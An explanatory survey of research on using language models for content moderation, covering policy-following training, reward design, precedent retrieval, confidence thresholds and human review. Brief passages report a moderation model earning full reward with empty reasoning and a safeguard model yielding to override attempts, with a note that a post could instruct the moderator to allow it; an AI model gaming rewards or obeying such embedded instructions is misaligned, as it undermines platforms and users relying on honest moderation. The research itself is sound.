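Comparisons between language models and human reviewers can quickly go out of date because developers keep finding better ways to train and prompt the models. Some methods teach a model to read whatever policy it receives. Others teach it one platform's decisions, or replace the policy text with a library of past cases. A model trained on one platform's decisions may closely match that platform's experts but be unable to apply a policy it has never seen.

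### Contradictory labels for the same post

An ordinary moderation dataset gives each post one label, so a model can learn what violations usually look like without reading any rules. To prevent this, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, their small policy-following model, on the same posts under policies that contradict one another. For the neighbourhood forum, the training data might look like this:

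| Policy | "Dan is useless. The brakes he fixed still squeal." | "Dan is ugly. The brakes he fixed still squeal." |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every insult to a named person | Violation | Violation |
| Remove insults to a named person, except remarks about a seller's work or ability | Allowed | Violation |
| Remove only threats | Allowed | Allowed |

A model that ignored the policy would give each post the same label in every row, so it could get at most four of the six answers right. But a model that responded only to how strict each policy sounds could get five right. It would correctly remove both posts under the first policy and keep both under the third, and it would get one right under the second if it gave both posts the same label.

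The training data therefore needs small differences between policies as well as large ones. In each of seven harm areas, the researchers wrote a moderate policy and four variants, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made three to five smaller edits to each version, such as dropping one group from a list of protected groups. This produced up to 25 policies per area, each with its own labels for the same posts. The small edits matter most for borderline content, where one definition or exception can decide the case.

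Contradictory labels are useful only if each policy gives a clear answer. If a policy is vague, a model can still do well by relying on its general sense of what is offensive. The researchers looked for vague wording by comparing two versions of each policy:

1. They drafted a policy.
2. Claude 3 Opus rewrote it in different words with the same meaning, and they corrected the result lightly.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, labelled the same posts under both wordings.
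4. The researchers read only the posts whose two labels differed, decided which label followed the policy more faithfully, and revised the policy.
5. They repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

F1 here treats one set of labels as the reference for the other. If each wording flags 100 posts and 90 of these are the same, then

F1 = 2 × 90 / (100 + 100) = 0.90

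At the threshold, one flag in ten still depends on the wording. The researchers corrected the remaining mismatches by hand.

This procedure finds unclear wording but misses any mistake that SafetyKit makes under both versions. If the tool wrongly removed an exempt review of Dan's work both times, the labels would match and nobody would look at the post. The paper describes the 0.9 threshold as agreement among human readers, but the procedure measures agreement between two runs of the same tool.

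The policies also exclude rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true, since these require outside information or subjective interpretation. This keeps the training labels clean, but it also means CoPE was not trained to judge intent, which is one of the main difficulties with borderline content.

### CoPE against GPT-4o

The table gives F1 as a percentage for CoPE, which has 9 billion parameters, and two general-purpose models.

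| Test set | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| Hate speech (Ethos, an outside dataset) | 84 | 84 | 74 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | 49 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 |

The largest difference between CoPE and GPT-4o is on harassment, where GPT-4o never flagged an acceptable text (100% precision) but missed about five in six violations (17% recall). GPT-4o may be able to recognise more violations than it flags, so a prompt that made it less cautious might have narrowed the gap. GPT-4o is also well behind today's best models.

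CoPE and GPT-4o tied on Ethos, the only test set in the table that the researchers mark as external. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, two guard models with fixed taxonomies, came within two points of them. If a model can do that well using its maker's own definition of hate speech, Ethos is a weak test of how well models read a policy.

The same procedure that produced CoPE's training data also produced the labels for the other test sets. The researchers held back some posts and some policy variants, so CoPE could not simply have memorised the answers. But unlike GPT-4o, it had learned how SafetyKit and the researchers resolve doubtful cases. The held-back policies also shared the format and subjects of the training policies, which makes them much easier to apply than an unfamiliar platform's full rulebook. Chakrabarti and Willner work at Zentropi, which offers CoPE, so they have a commercial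 interest in the result.

The comparison also leaves out Gemma 2, the Google model CoPE was trained from, so it doesn't show how much the contradictory labels contributed. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) offers some support for the general approach. It found that image-reading models often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow a changed policy, and that a model trained for changing policies did better. But training models to follow policies does not always work. DynaGuard-8B responded less than an ordinary model when researchers deleted the rule that the content broke, and Shieldstral did worse than its general-purpose counterpart on Bluesky posts.

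### Writing out the reasoning first

CoPE answers with a single digit, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models reason in writing before they give a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as an open version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching human experts' correct judgements.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares these models on three tests. The first, mentioned earlier, requires the right label under every policy in the prompt.

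| Model | Right under every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

On the two public datasets, the special training added only about 2.5 to 4 points, much less than on the first test. Part of the difference comes from the first test's scoring, which magnifies small improvements, as SafePyramid's exact matching does. For example, if each text had five policies and errors were independent, the smaller model's rise from 32.1% to 43.6% would correspond to a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% on each policy. The first test also uses OpenAI's own policies and labels, so some of the gain on it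 may come from learning how OpenAI's experts interpret their rules.

An outside test found a smaller benefit. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the bank Capital One, tested models on policies in categories excluded from its own model's training. SafeGuard-20b, apparently the paper's name for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, had an F1 of 86.7%, compared with 85.9% for gpt-oss-20b. Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose model with no moderation training, scored 88.8%, slightly above the paper's own model.

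When the researchers raised SafeGuard-20b's reasoning effort from low to high, its F1 fell to 77.7% and its average response time rose from 8 to 63 seconds. Its score dropped on all six of the paper's datasets, which suggests a general problem, such as overlong answers, rather than difficulty with unfamiliar policies. But more reasoning helped GPT-5.5 on SafePyramid's hardest policies, so the best setting seems to depend on both the model and the task.

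AdaGuard decides for each rule whether to reason before giving a verdict. During training, whenever the model reasoned about a rule, the researchers also had it answer without reasoning and compared the two verdicts. The reward was highest (+1.5) when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and lowest (−1.25) when it made a right one wrong. With this training, the model matched the 88.2% it scored when it reasoned about every rule, but took 7.5 seconds instead of 11.6. Without reasoning, it scored 86.6% in 2.6 seconds. Reasoning therefore raised the score by less than two points on this test, though the benefit may be larger on hard cases than this average over easy and hard ones shows.

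OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that differ from the policy in the prompt. The company chose not to train the reasoning directly so that it would remain useful for monitoring the model.

OpenAI also says that the models can be too slow and costly to run on all of a platform's content. For its own products, it uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner should examine. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches.

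The special training may also have made the models easier to manipulate. In a chat test where user messages tried to override the operator's instructions, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted 51% of the attempts, compared with 64% for gpt-oss-20b. A user could write a post that tells the moderating model to allow it, although OpenAI did not test that situation.

### Learning from a few hundred expert labels

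OpenAI's method depends on expert judgements, which are scarce. Liu and colleagues at Meta estimate that going from a few hundred expert labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much. To get more out of a small number of labels, they used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models on three of Meta's moderation tasks.

For each post, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i receives a reward Rᵢ. The training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

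advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model judges a post eight times and gets a reward of 1 for each correct label and 0 for each wrong one. If six answers are correct, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the correct answers. Models trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models trained to copy the labels on tens of thousands.

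However, rewarding only the correct label let the model earn the full reward without useful reasoning. A compiler can check code, and software can often check the steps of a mathematical argument, but no program can confirm that a model has read a policy exception correctly. The model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and were often little more than "true" or "false". They seemed to contain fewer false statements as training went on, mainly because they contained fewer statements of any kind.

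Liu and colleagues responded with a reward made of four equal parts:

R = (R_accuracy + R_format + R_length + R_rubric) / 4

The first part rewards the correct label, the second rewards an answer in the required format, and the third rewards an explanation within a target range of lengths. For the fourth, another language model or a human annotator uses a rubric to grade whether the reasoning follows the instructions and applies the policy correctly. The table shows how F1 on one task changed as the researchers added rewards.

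| Rewards used | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Plus length | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Plus rubric | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The rubric helped both models, while length helped only one. The test was too small for precise estimates, and the uncertainty ranges for Qwen2.5-VL-7B at the start (0.40–0.55) and end (0.50–0.70) overlap. The gain is less likely to be luck because both models improved by similar amounts. But if the grader is a model with its own priors, the rubric reward may teach those priors along with the policy.

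Technical settings can matter as much as the reward. On the same task, the researchers measured the share of violations a model could catch when 90% of its flags had to be correct. Increasing the number of samples used for each training update from 128 to 2,048 raised that share from 18% to 85%. A disappointing training result may therefore be poor evidence of what the model could learn.

### Sixty-one examples instead of 677

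Liu and colleagues then asked which examples the model learned most from. They had Qwen3-8B judge each of 677 labelled examples six times, and sorted the examples by whether its judgments were always right, always wrong or inconsistent.

| Training examples | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 |
| Always right or inconsistent | 601 | 0.86 |
| Always right | 566 | 0.79 |
| Inconsistent | 61 | 0.88 |

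Training on the 61 inconsistent examples, which the model only sometimes got right, worked as well as training on all 677. The counts contain an error, because these 61, the 76 it always got wrong and the 566 it always got right add up to 703, not 677. Removing the 76 leaves 601, so either the inconsistent group had 35 examples or the always-right group had 540. Either way, the inconsistent group was less than a tenth of the data.

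The advantage formula helps explain the result. If every answer to a post earns the same reward, each answer's advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that post, so the accuracy reward teaches it only about posts it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Posts the model always gets wrong may also have incorrect labels or depend on decisions that the policy doesn't contain. The paper reports that removing them consistently improved performance, but F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.86, so it is safer to conclude that they contributed little.

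This could save a platform much of its experts' time. Finding posts on which a model contradicts itself requires no labels, so the platform could run the model several times on unlabelled posts and send experts only those posts. This remains to be tested, because Meta's researchers sorted examples that already had labels, on one task. The F1 of 0.87 is much higher than the 0.61 that the same model reached on the same task in the reward experiment, so the two experiments evidently differed in other ways and their scores should not be compared.

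### Unreliable or unable

When a model answers inconsistently, training may give it a new ability or may only make it use an existing one more reliably. Liu and colleagues tested this on another task by comparing the model's accuracy on a single answer with how often at least half of 32 answers were correct.

| Model | One answer | At least half of 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.72 | 0.77 |
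| After reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Before reinforcement learning, when the model had only learned to copy labelled examples, asking it the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer raised its accuracy by 5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a single answer by 10 points, after which taking a majority added only 1 more. Taking a majority without reinforcement learning therefore achieved about half of the improvement.

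Voting helps with posts that a model usually judges correctly. If it judges a post correctly 60% of the time, there is about a 91% chance that at least half of 32 independent answers will be correct. If it is right only 30% of the time, the chance is about 1%. The other half of the improvement must therefore have come from posts where training changed the model's usual answer. The model may have become better at applying the policy to those posts, or learned how Meta's experts decide cases that the policy leaves open.

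Liu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the training mainly teaches the model to choose correct answers it could already produce. They rely partly on pass@N, the chance that at least one of N answers is correct, which is weak evidence of ability on a yes-or-no question. If a post violates the policy, a model that guesses "violation" at random one time in ten has a 97% chance of being right at least once in 32 attempts. The majority scores are better evidence, and they suggest that unreliability explains only part of the shortfall.

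### When the verdict contradicts the reasoning

A model can also reason correctly and then give a verdict that does not follow. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this mistake: under-enforcement, where the reasoning identifies a violation but the verdict is "safe", and over-enforcement, where the reasoning supports allowing the content but the verdict is "unsafe".

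To reduce both, the researchers gave a larger model a written safety policy, a text and its correct label, and asked it to write an explanation. Judge models scored each explanation on whether it applied the policy correctly and whether the verdict followed from it. The researchers then trained a smaller model on the explanations that scored well. In a second stage, they identified the parts of the model most active in producing the reasoning and the verdict, and trained it to keep those parts working together as they do in consistent answers.

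The 7-billion-parameter version's average F1 rose from 70% to 82% on user prompts and from 68% to 82% on chatbot replies. Its consistency score on the prompts rose from about 8.0 to 9.4, on what appears to be a ten-point scale. Nearly all of the F1 gain came from the filtered explanations, since the model scored 81% on both kinds of text without the second stage.

Greater consistency did not always mean greater accuracy. A version trained instead to prefer some answers over others had a higher consistency score than ConsisGuard (9.65 against 9.36 on prompts) but a slightly lower F1. A model can misread an exception and then apply that misreading consistently. Small differences in the consistency scores mean little, because the scores come from judge models and the paper gives the untrained model 8.02 in one comparison and 8.39 in another.

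Wang and colleagues tested a single general safety policy on chatbot conversations, which is much simpler than applying a platform's changing rules to posts. But a mismatch between reasoning and verdict is one of the few mistakes a platform can look for without knowing the correct answer. A second model could read each explanation and flag cases where the verdict doesn't follow from it.

Other researchers make the model reason in a fixed order. Li and colleagues have their model first state what the author is trying to do, then pick out the relevant rules, and finally give a verdict with the number of any rule broken. They found it more robust to determine intent before looking at the rules, which keeps the two questions separate. *SingGuard* checks every active rule in turn, but skips the written reasoning when its first answer is confident. A rule number makes a verdict easier for a moderator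 to check, but the model could still miss an exception elsewhere in the policy.

### Training a filter for one set of rules

A platform whose rules rarely change may not need a model that can apply any policy it is given. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025), in *SGM*, trained small filters on 17 specific chatbot rules on subjects such as diet, religion and financial advice. Language models wrote the questions and both compliant and violating replies, and a panel of models scored each reply against a rubric.

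The researchers compared the filters with general-purpose models given the rules in their prompts. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a compliant reply scores better than a violating one.

| Model | One rule at a time | All 17 rules together |
|---|---|---|
| SGM filter, 2 billion parameters | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.84 | 0.71 |

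All three general-purpose models did worse when they had to apply every rule at once. A platform that uses prompts might therefore get better results by splitting its policy into separate questions, although on SafePyramid splitting helped mainly where rules depended on one another.

Some of the mistakes came from learned priors. When a rule forbade pork, the general-purpose models often approved a lasagne recipe that contained it, because pork is normal in lasagne. A filter trained on the rule learned to reject the recipe.

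The test favours the filters, since they learned from the same panel of models that supplied the reference scores. The general-purpose models are also old. Like any fixed-taxonomy guard model, a filter trained on one set of rules has to be retrained on newly generated data when the rules change.

### Deciding by precedent

A model can also moderate content without seeing a written policy when it makes a decision. Majumdar and colleagues found that, on Bluesky, well-chosen past decisions could guide a strong model about as well as the policy text. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and judges each new post by a vote among past decisions. The researchers work at Xiaohongshu and used the set of 50,000 RedNotes posts about hostility between men and women.

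1. A specially trained model, NoteCap, extracts the phrases that might matter to a moderator, along with the post's main claim, topic and style.
2. Software turns this record into an embedding and finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
3. Each of those cases votes for its own label, but only if it is similar enough to the new post. Every case has its own similarity threshold, which is higher for cases where the hostility is subtle.
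4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case passes its threshold, the post goes to a human reviewer.

When the policy changes, moderators update the labels in the library, and the software and models stay the same. To test this, the researchers revised the policy's exceptions, which changed the correct label for 20% of the posts. The table gives recall averaged over the four label levels, which range from safe to high-risk.

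| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84% | 83% |
| Class-RAG (a trained classifier that also sees similar cases) | 79% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained on the original labels | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, policy and unchanging examples | 65% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, policy only | 50% | 46% |

The trained Qwen model's score fell about as much as it would have if the model had kept applying the old policy. If it were right on 77% of the 80% of posts whose labels stayed the same, and wrong on every post whose label changed, it would score about 62%. CaseLaw kept up with the revision and lost almost nothing, because people had relabeled the affected cases in its library. If the changes were spread evenly, that would be about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases, many more than the few hundred expert labels in Meta's experiments.

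The general-purpose model did poorly with the policy alone, scoring 50% where random guessing would score 25%. Precedents may have helped so much because they include decisions missing from the policy, such as how expert moderators handle sarcasm. If so, the 50% score reflects gaps in the policy as well as the model's poor reading of it.

On Bluesky, the most similar past posts made the worst examples, perhaps because none of the safe posts were crude. CaseLaw may avoid this problem because its library includes posts that moderators examined and allowed.

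Recall also depends on how the software measures similarity. In a test with 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts, recall for the unsafe posts was 65% when the software compared the full posts, 73% when it compared ordinary summaries and 85% when it compared NoteCap's records. Two posts about the same quarrel can be very similar overall and differ only in the phrase that makes one of them a violation, and a summary may drop that phrase.

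Because CaseLaw never reads the policy, it cannot apply a new exception until the library contains cases that illustrate the exception. The results also combine posts whose labels changed with posts whose labels didn't, so they don't show how often the system missed the new exceptions or applied them too widely.

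## Confidence scores, thresholds and human review

CaseLaw sends a post to a human reviewer when none of its past cases is similar enough. A platform that puts its policy in a prompt can make a similar choice using p, the model's estimate of how likely the post is to violate the policy. It needs two thresholds instead of one:

remove the post if p ≥ τ_high

send it to a person if τ_low < p < τ_high

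leave it up if p ≤ τ_low

Platforms used classifiers in a similar way before they used language models. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that uses the prediction to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer.

Because the thresholds are separate from the model, a platform can become stricter or more lenient without retraining it. After 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the threshold for its classifier of graphic and violent content. The change covered posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages, according to the Oversight Board's account in CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law. The Board found that Meta became less likely to miss violations but more likely to remove acceptable posts about the conflict. Meta had not restored the old thresholds when the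 Board ruled, according to The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes*. In 2025, Meta moved in the other direction, saying it would stop demoting most posts that its systems predicted might be violations and would require "greater confidence that the content violates" before demoting the rest, as Futurism reported.

Two thresholds help only if borderline posts get middling scores. It also helps if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the posts scored 0.7 are violations. But calibration is not enough, because if 2.4% of posts are violations, a model that gives every post a score of 0.024 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which posts to review.

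### Errors and workload for 10,000 posts

Suppose a platform runs Gemini 3.5 Flash on 10,000 posts, with the error rates that Majumdar and colleagues measured on random Bluesky posts. About 240 of the posts are violations. The model finds 160 of them, misses 80 and wrongly flags 130 allowed posts. The table divides these totals into invented score bands.

| Score | Violations | Allowed posts | Decision without review |
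|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 20 | Remove |
| Upper middle | 60 | 110 | Remove |
| Lower middle | 50 | 350 | Leave up |
| Low | 30 | 9,280 | Leave up |

The number of errors then depends on which bands the platform sends to people, and on how often those people are right.

| Bands that people review | Reviews | Errors if reviewers are always right | Errors if reviewers get 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
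| None | 0 | 210 | 210 |
| Upper middle | 170 | 100 | 117 |
| Both middle bands | 570 | 50 | 107 |
| All but the low band | 690 | 30 | 99 |

Reviewing the upper middle band prevents about 100 errors for 170 reviews. Reviewing the lower middle band as well takes another 400 reviews and prevents 50 more errors if reviewers are perfect, but only 10 if they get one post in ten wrong, because the model had already judged 87.5% of those posts correctly. More review is therefore worth little unless people are clearly better than the model on the posts they receive.

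Suppose another model makes the same 210 errors but scores every post close to 0 or 1. People could still check all 290 flagged posts, which would prevent the 130 wrongful removals. But the 80 missed violations would be among the other 9,710 posts, and the scores wouldn't help reviewers find them.

### Why reasoning pushes scores to the extremes

Models that reason in writing tend to produce scores like these. Liu and colleagues explain why in their study at Meta. The score comes from the probability the model gives to the label at the end of its answer. By then, the model has usually written its conclusion, so the label only repeats it. The software is measuring

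P(violation | reasoning, prompt)

when the platform wants P(violation | prompt). On the post about Dan, one run might conclude that the exception for criticism of services applies, and give a score of 0.01. Another might conclude that it does not, and give 0.99. Neither score would show that the case was close.

In the Apple paper *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) followed this process by stopping models partway through their reasoning and recording the probability of an "unsafe" verdict at each point. For one harmless message, the probability rose from 9% to 99%. The average probability also rose steadily for harmless texts that the models wrongly flagged, though some rise is expected because this average includes only texts that ended with the wrong verdict.

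The comparison with reasoning switched off is more convincing. The researchers set the threshold so that a safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B flagged no more than 1% of harmless texts. The model then caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning but only 13.8% with it, even though reasoning generally improved overall accuracy. A 1% limit is not unusually strict for a platform, since it would allow 98 wrongful removals in the example of 10,000 posts.

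Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked even worse. The table shows the share of unsafe texts that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, caught under the same 1% limit.

| Source of the score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Confidence stated by the model | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Chegini and colleagues suggest that stated confidence falls into a few distinct values, which makes it hard to set a precise threshold.

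### Spreading the scores out

In principle, the score that the platform wants is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(violation | prompt) = Σ P(violation | r, prompt) × P(r | prompt)

Here r is one possible piece of reasoning, and the sum covers all of them. Nobody can list them all, so Liu and colleagues ran the model N times and averaged the scores:

p ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

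If six of ten runs on the post about Dan gave 0.99 and four gave 0.01, the average would be about 0.60, and the post would go to a person.

Averaging several sampled answers raised recall at 90% precision by 0.03 to 0.05 on one of Meta's tasks, with little gain beyond four samples. The averaging itself may account for less than half of that gain. The baseline used the model's most likely answer, and replacing it with a single random sample raised recall by 0.03 without any averaging. Using eight samples also raised it by only 0.03. Averaging therefore added at most 0.02, which is no larger than the variation between settings.

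Repeated sampling also can't reveal mistakes that a model makes every time. When Qwen3-8B judged each of Meta's training examples six times, the examples it always got wrong outnumbered those where its answer varied. More than half of its errors in any single run would therefore be on examples where its answer never varied.

Changing the format of the answer helped much more. Liu and colleagues had a model give a first verdict, then answer smaller questions about the evidence, such as whether the post contained a link, and then give a final verdict. On one task, recall at 90% precision rose from 0.05 to 0.59. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance at all thresholds, rose less, from 0.77 to 0.89.

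Recall at a fixed precision can jump like this when scores bunch together. If 85% of the posts scored close to 1 are violations, there may be no threshold that catches many violations with 90% precision. Spreading those scores out slightly lets the platform drop the weakest flags and keep the rest. Why the extra steps spread the scores is less clear, since the model still gives its final verdict after text that already contains one.

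Chegini and colleagues found that telling QwQ-32B to flag a text only if it was at least 90% certain also helped. With reasoning on, this instruction raised recall under the 1% limit from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat. Averaging the scores from runs with and without reasoning worked well too, but they tested this on checking whether answers matched their source documents, not on moderation.

### Scoring severity instead of probability

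Developers can also train a model to write a graded score directly. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rate the severity of content from 0 to 100. Severity differs from the probability of a violation, because a policy can plainly forbid a mild insult. A platform sets its strictness by choosing a threshold, with suggested values of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose.

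To test this, the researchers built FlexBench, a set of 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 chatbot exchanges, each labeled with one of five severity levels. Strict enforcement allows only benign content, moderate enforcement also allows the next level, and loose enforcement forbids only the two most severe levels. The researchers gave GPT-5 written instructions for each setting and tuned thresholds for the two guard models. The table shows F1 on the user prompts, and its last row gives the score a model would get by flagging everything.

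| Model | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0% | 83.1% | 78.3% |
| FlexGuard, suggested thresholds | 80.6% | 83.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0% | 75.2% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7% | 54.0% | 56.6% |
| Flagging everything | 66.7% | 54.5% | 40.0% |

Ding and colleagues interpret the falling F1 scores as a failure to adapt to different levels of strictness. But violations become rarer, from half the prompts under strict enforcement to a quarter under loose enforcement, and this alone lowers F1. If a model had 83% recall and a 17% false positive rate at both levels, its F1 would fall from 83% to 71%, which is most of Qwen3Guard's drop. FlexGuard's F1 fell much less, so it seems to rank severity better.

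However, the comparison may favour FlexGuard, because the same language model may have scored its training data and drafted the benchmark's labels, which people then corrected. The paper reports the same agreement with people for both tasks, 69.9% on prompts and 63.2% on replies.

A severity threshold also can't express an exception. "Dan is useless" and "Dan is ugly" are about equally severe, but a forum might allow remarks about a seller's work and forbid remarks about appearance. This may be one reason FlexGuard did so poorly on SafePyramid's linked rules.

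### Do models know which cases are hard?

A platform could use uncertainty to find posts that the model is likely to get wrong or that people would disagree about. Recent studies suggest that models can help find both kinds, but that their stated confidence is unreliable.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small second model to predict whether a language model's answer was right. Its inputs included the label probabilities, the stated confidence and two extra answers the language model could give, one for inconclusive evidence and one for an inconclusive policy definition. On the post about Dan, the first would fit doubts about whether the writer was really a customer, and the second would fit doubts about the exception's scope. The researchers propose sending the first kind of case to senior reviewers and using the second to improve the policy.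 They left out step-by-step reasoning because it inflated the models' confidence.

In a test on about 900 answers from GPT-4o mini, 150 of them wrong, a second model chose which answers to send to people for review. The published costs imply that it caught about 100 errors by sending 148 answers. The best simple rule, based on label probabilities, needed 331 reviews to catch about as many. The second model's advantage was less consistent on videos in 12 languages, where some language models gained nothing.

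The financial savings are much smaller than the paper reports. It puts the cost at $38, compared with $127 for trusting every answer, but its formula subtracts the cost of each caught error twice. Counting each error and review once gives about $123. Review saved so little because the researchers assumed that a review costs 64% as much as an error, so it saves money only if the answer has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. A platform with cheaper reviews or costlier errors would save more.

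*Knowing When to Escalate* tested whether models can find posts that divide human raters. It gave five copies of GPT-5.4 Nano different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and compared their verdicts and reasons. The table shows the chance that each signal ranks a contested post above an uncontested one. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy's stated confidence | 0.61 |
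| Agreement across ten runs of one copy | 0.64 |
| Votes of the five copies | 0.66 |
| Votes and similarity of reasons combined | 0.72 |

Human raters disagreed most about posts on which the five copies of the model gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. Comparing reasons no longer helped when all five copies had the same instructions. Even the best signal is far from reliable. The copies split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so a platform that sent every split to human reviewers would automate only about a quarter of the decisions.

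A middling score does not guarantee a prompt review either. Meta's reviewers see the potentially most harmful content first, because they used to spend too much time on minor or clearly acceptable posts. The complaint about Dan would wait behind more serious cases. Meta is also replacing much of its human review with language models.

### Reasons and procedure instead of accuracy

Tao Huang argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) that accuracy is the wrong standard for hard cases. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer. In moderation, that answer can only come from people, who can disagree on hard cases even after long and careful argument. For example, the US Supreme Court decided 43 free-speech cases in the 20 years to June 2024, and 26 of them had dissenting opinions. Treating one side's answer as correct would impose that side's values on a global platform's users.

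Huang therefore wants platforms to judge decisions on hard cases by the quality of their reasons and whether users could take part, for example by commenting or appealing. Decisions on easy cases should still be accurate, fast and transparent. On this view, language models are most useful for separating hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions and helping human reviewers find context, while experts would still decide the hard cases.

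This is persuasive where a policy leaves the answer open. But Huang also counts cases as hard because their facts are complex or because several rules apply, and many of those have correct answers. Whether Dan's critic was a customer is a matter of fact, even if the moderators can't find out. Setting accuracy aside for such cases would hide a weakness in the models, which did far worse than trained experts on the RuleSafe-VL cases that depended on missing context.

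A model can also give plausible reasons for a wrong decision. Liu and colleagues found that some trained models supported their labels with plausible explanations that had no basis in the policy. Someone has to check an explanation's accuracy against the policy to know whether it justifies the decision.

A model can make errors when separating hard cases from easy ones. If it gives a hard post a confident score, the platform acts before any reviewer sees the post. To find out how often this happens, the platform has to have experts check a random sample of the confident decisions and count the mistakes. Huang points out that even a system with 99.99% accuracy would be worrying if its few errors fell mostly on minorities. The platform could discover this only by recording the errors and whom they affected.

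When the policy allows either verdict, as with the post calling Dan useless, a platform can still count how often nearly identical posts get different decisions.
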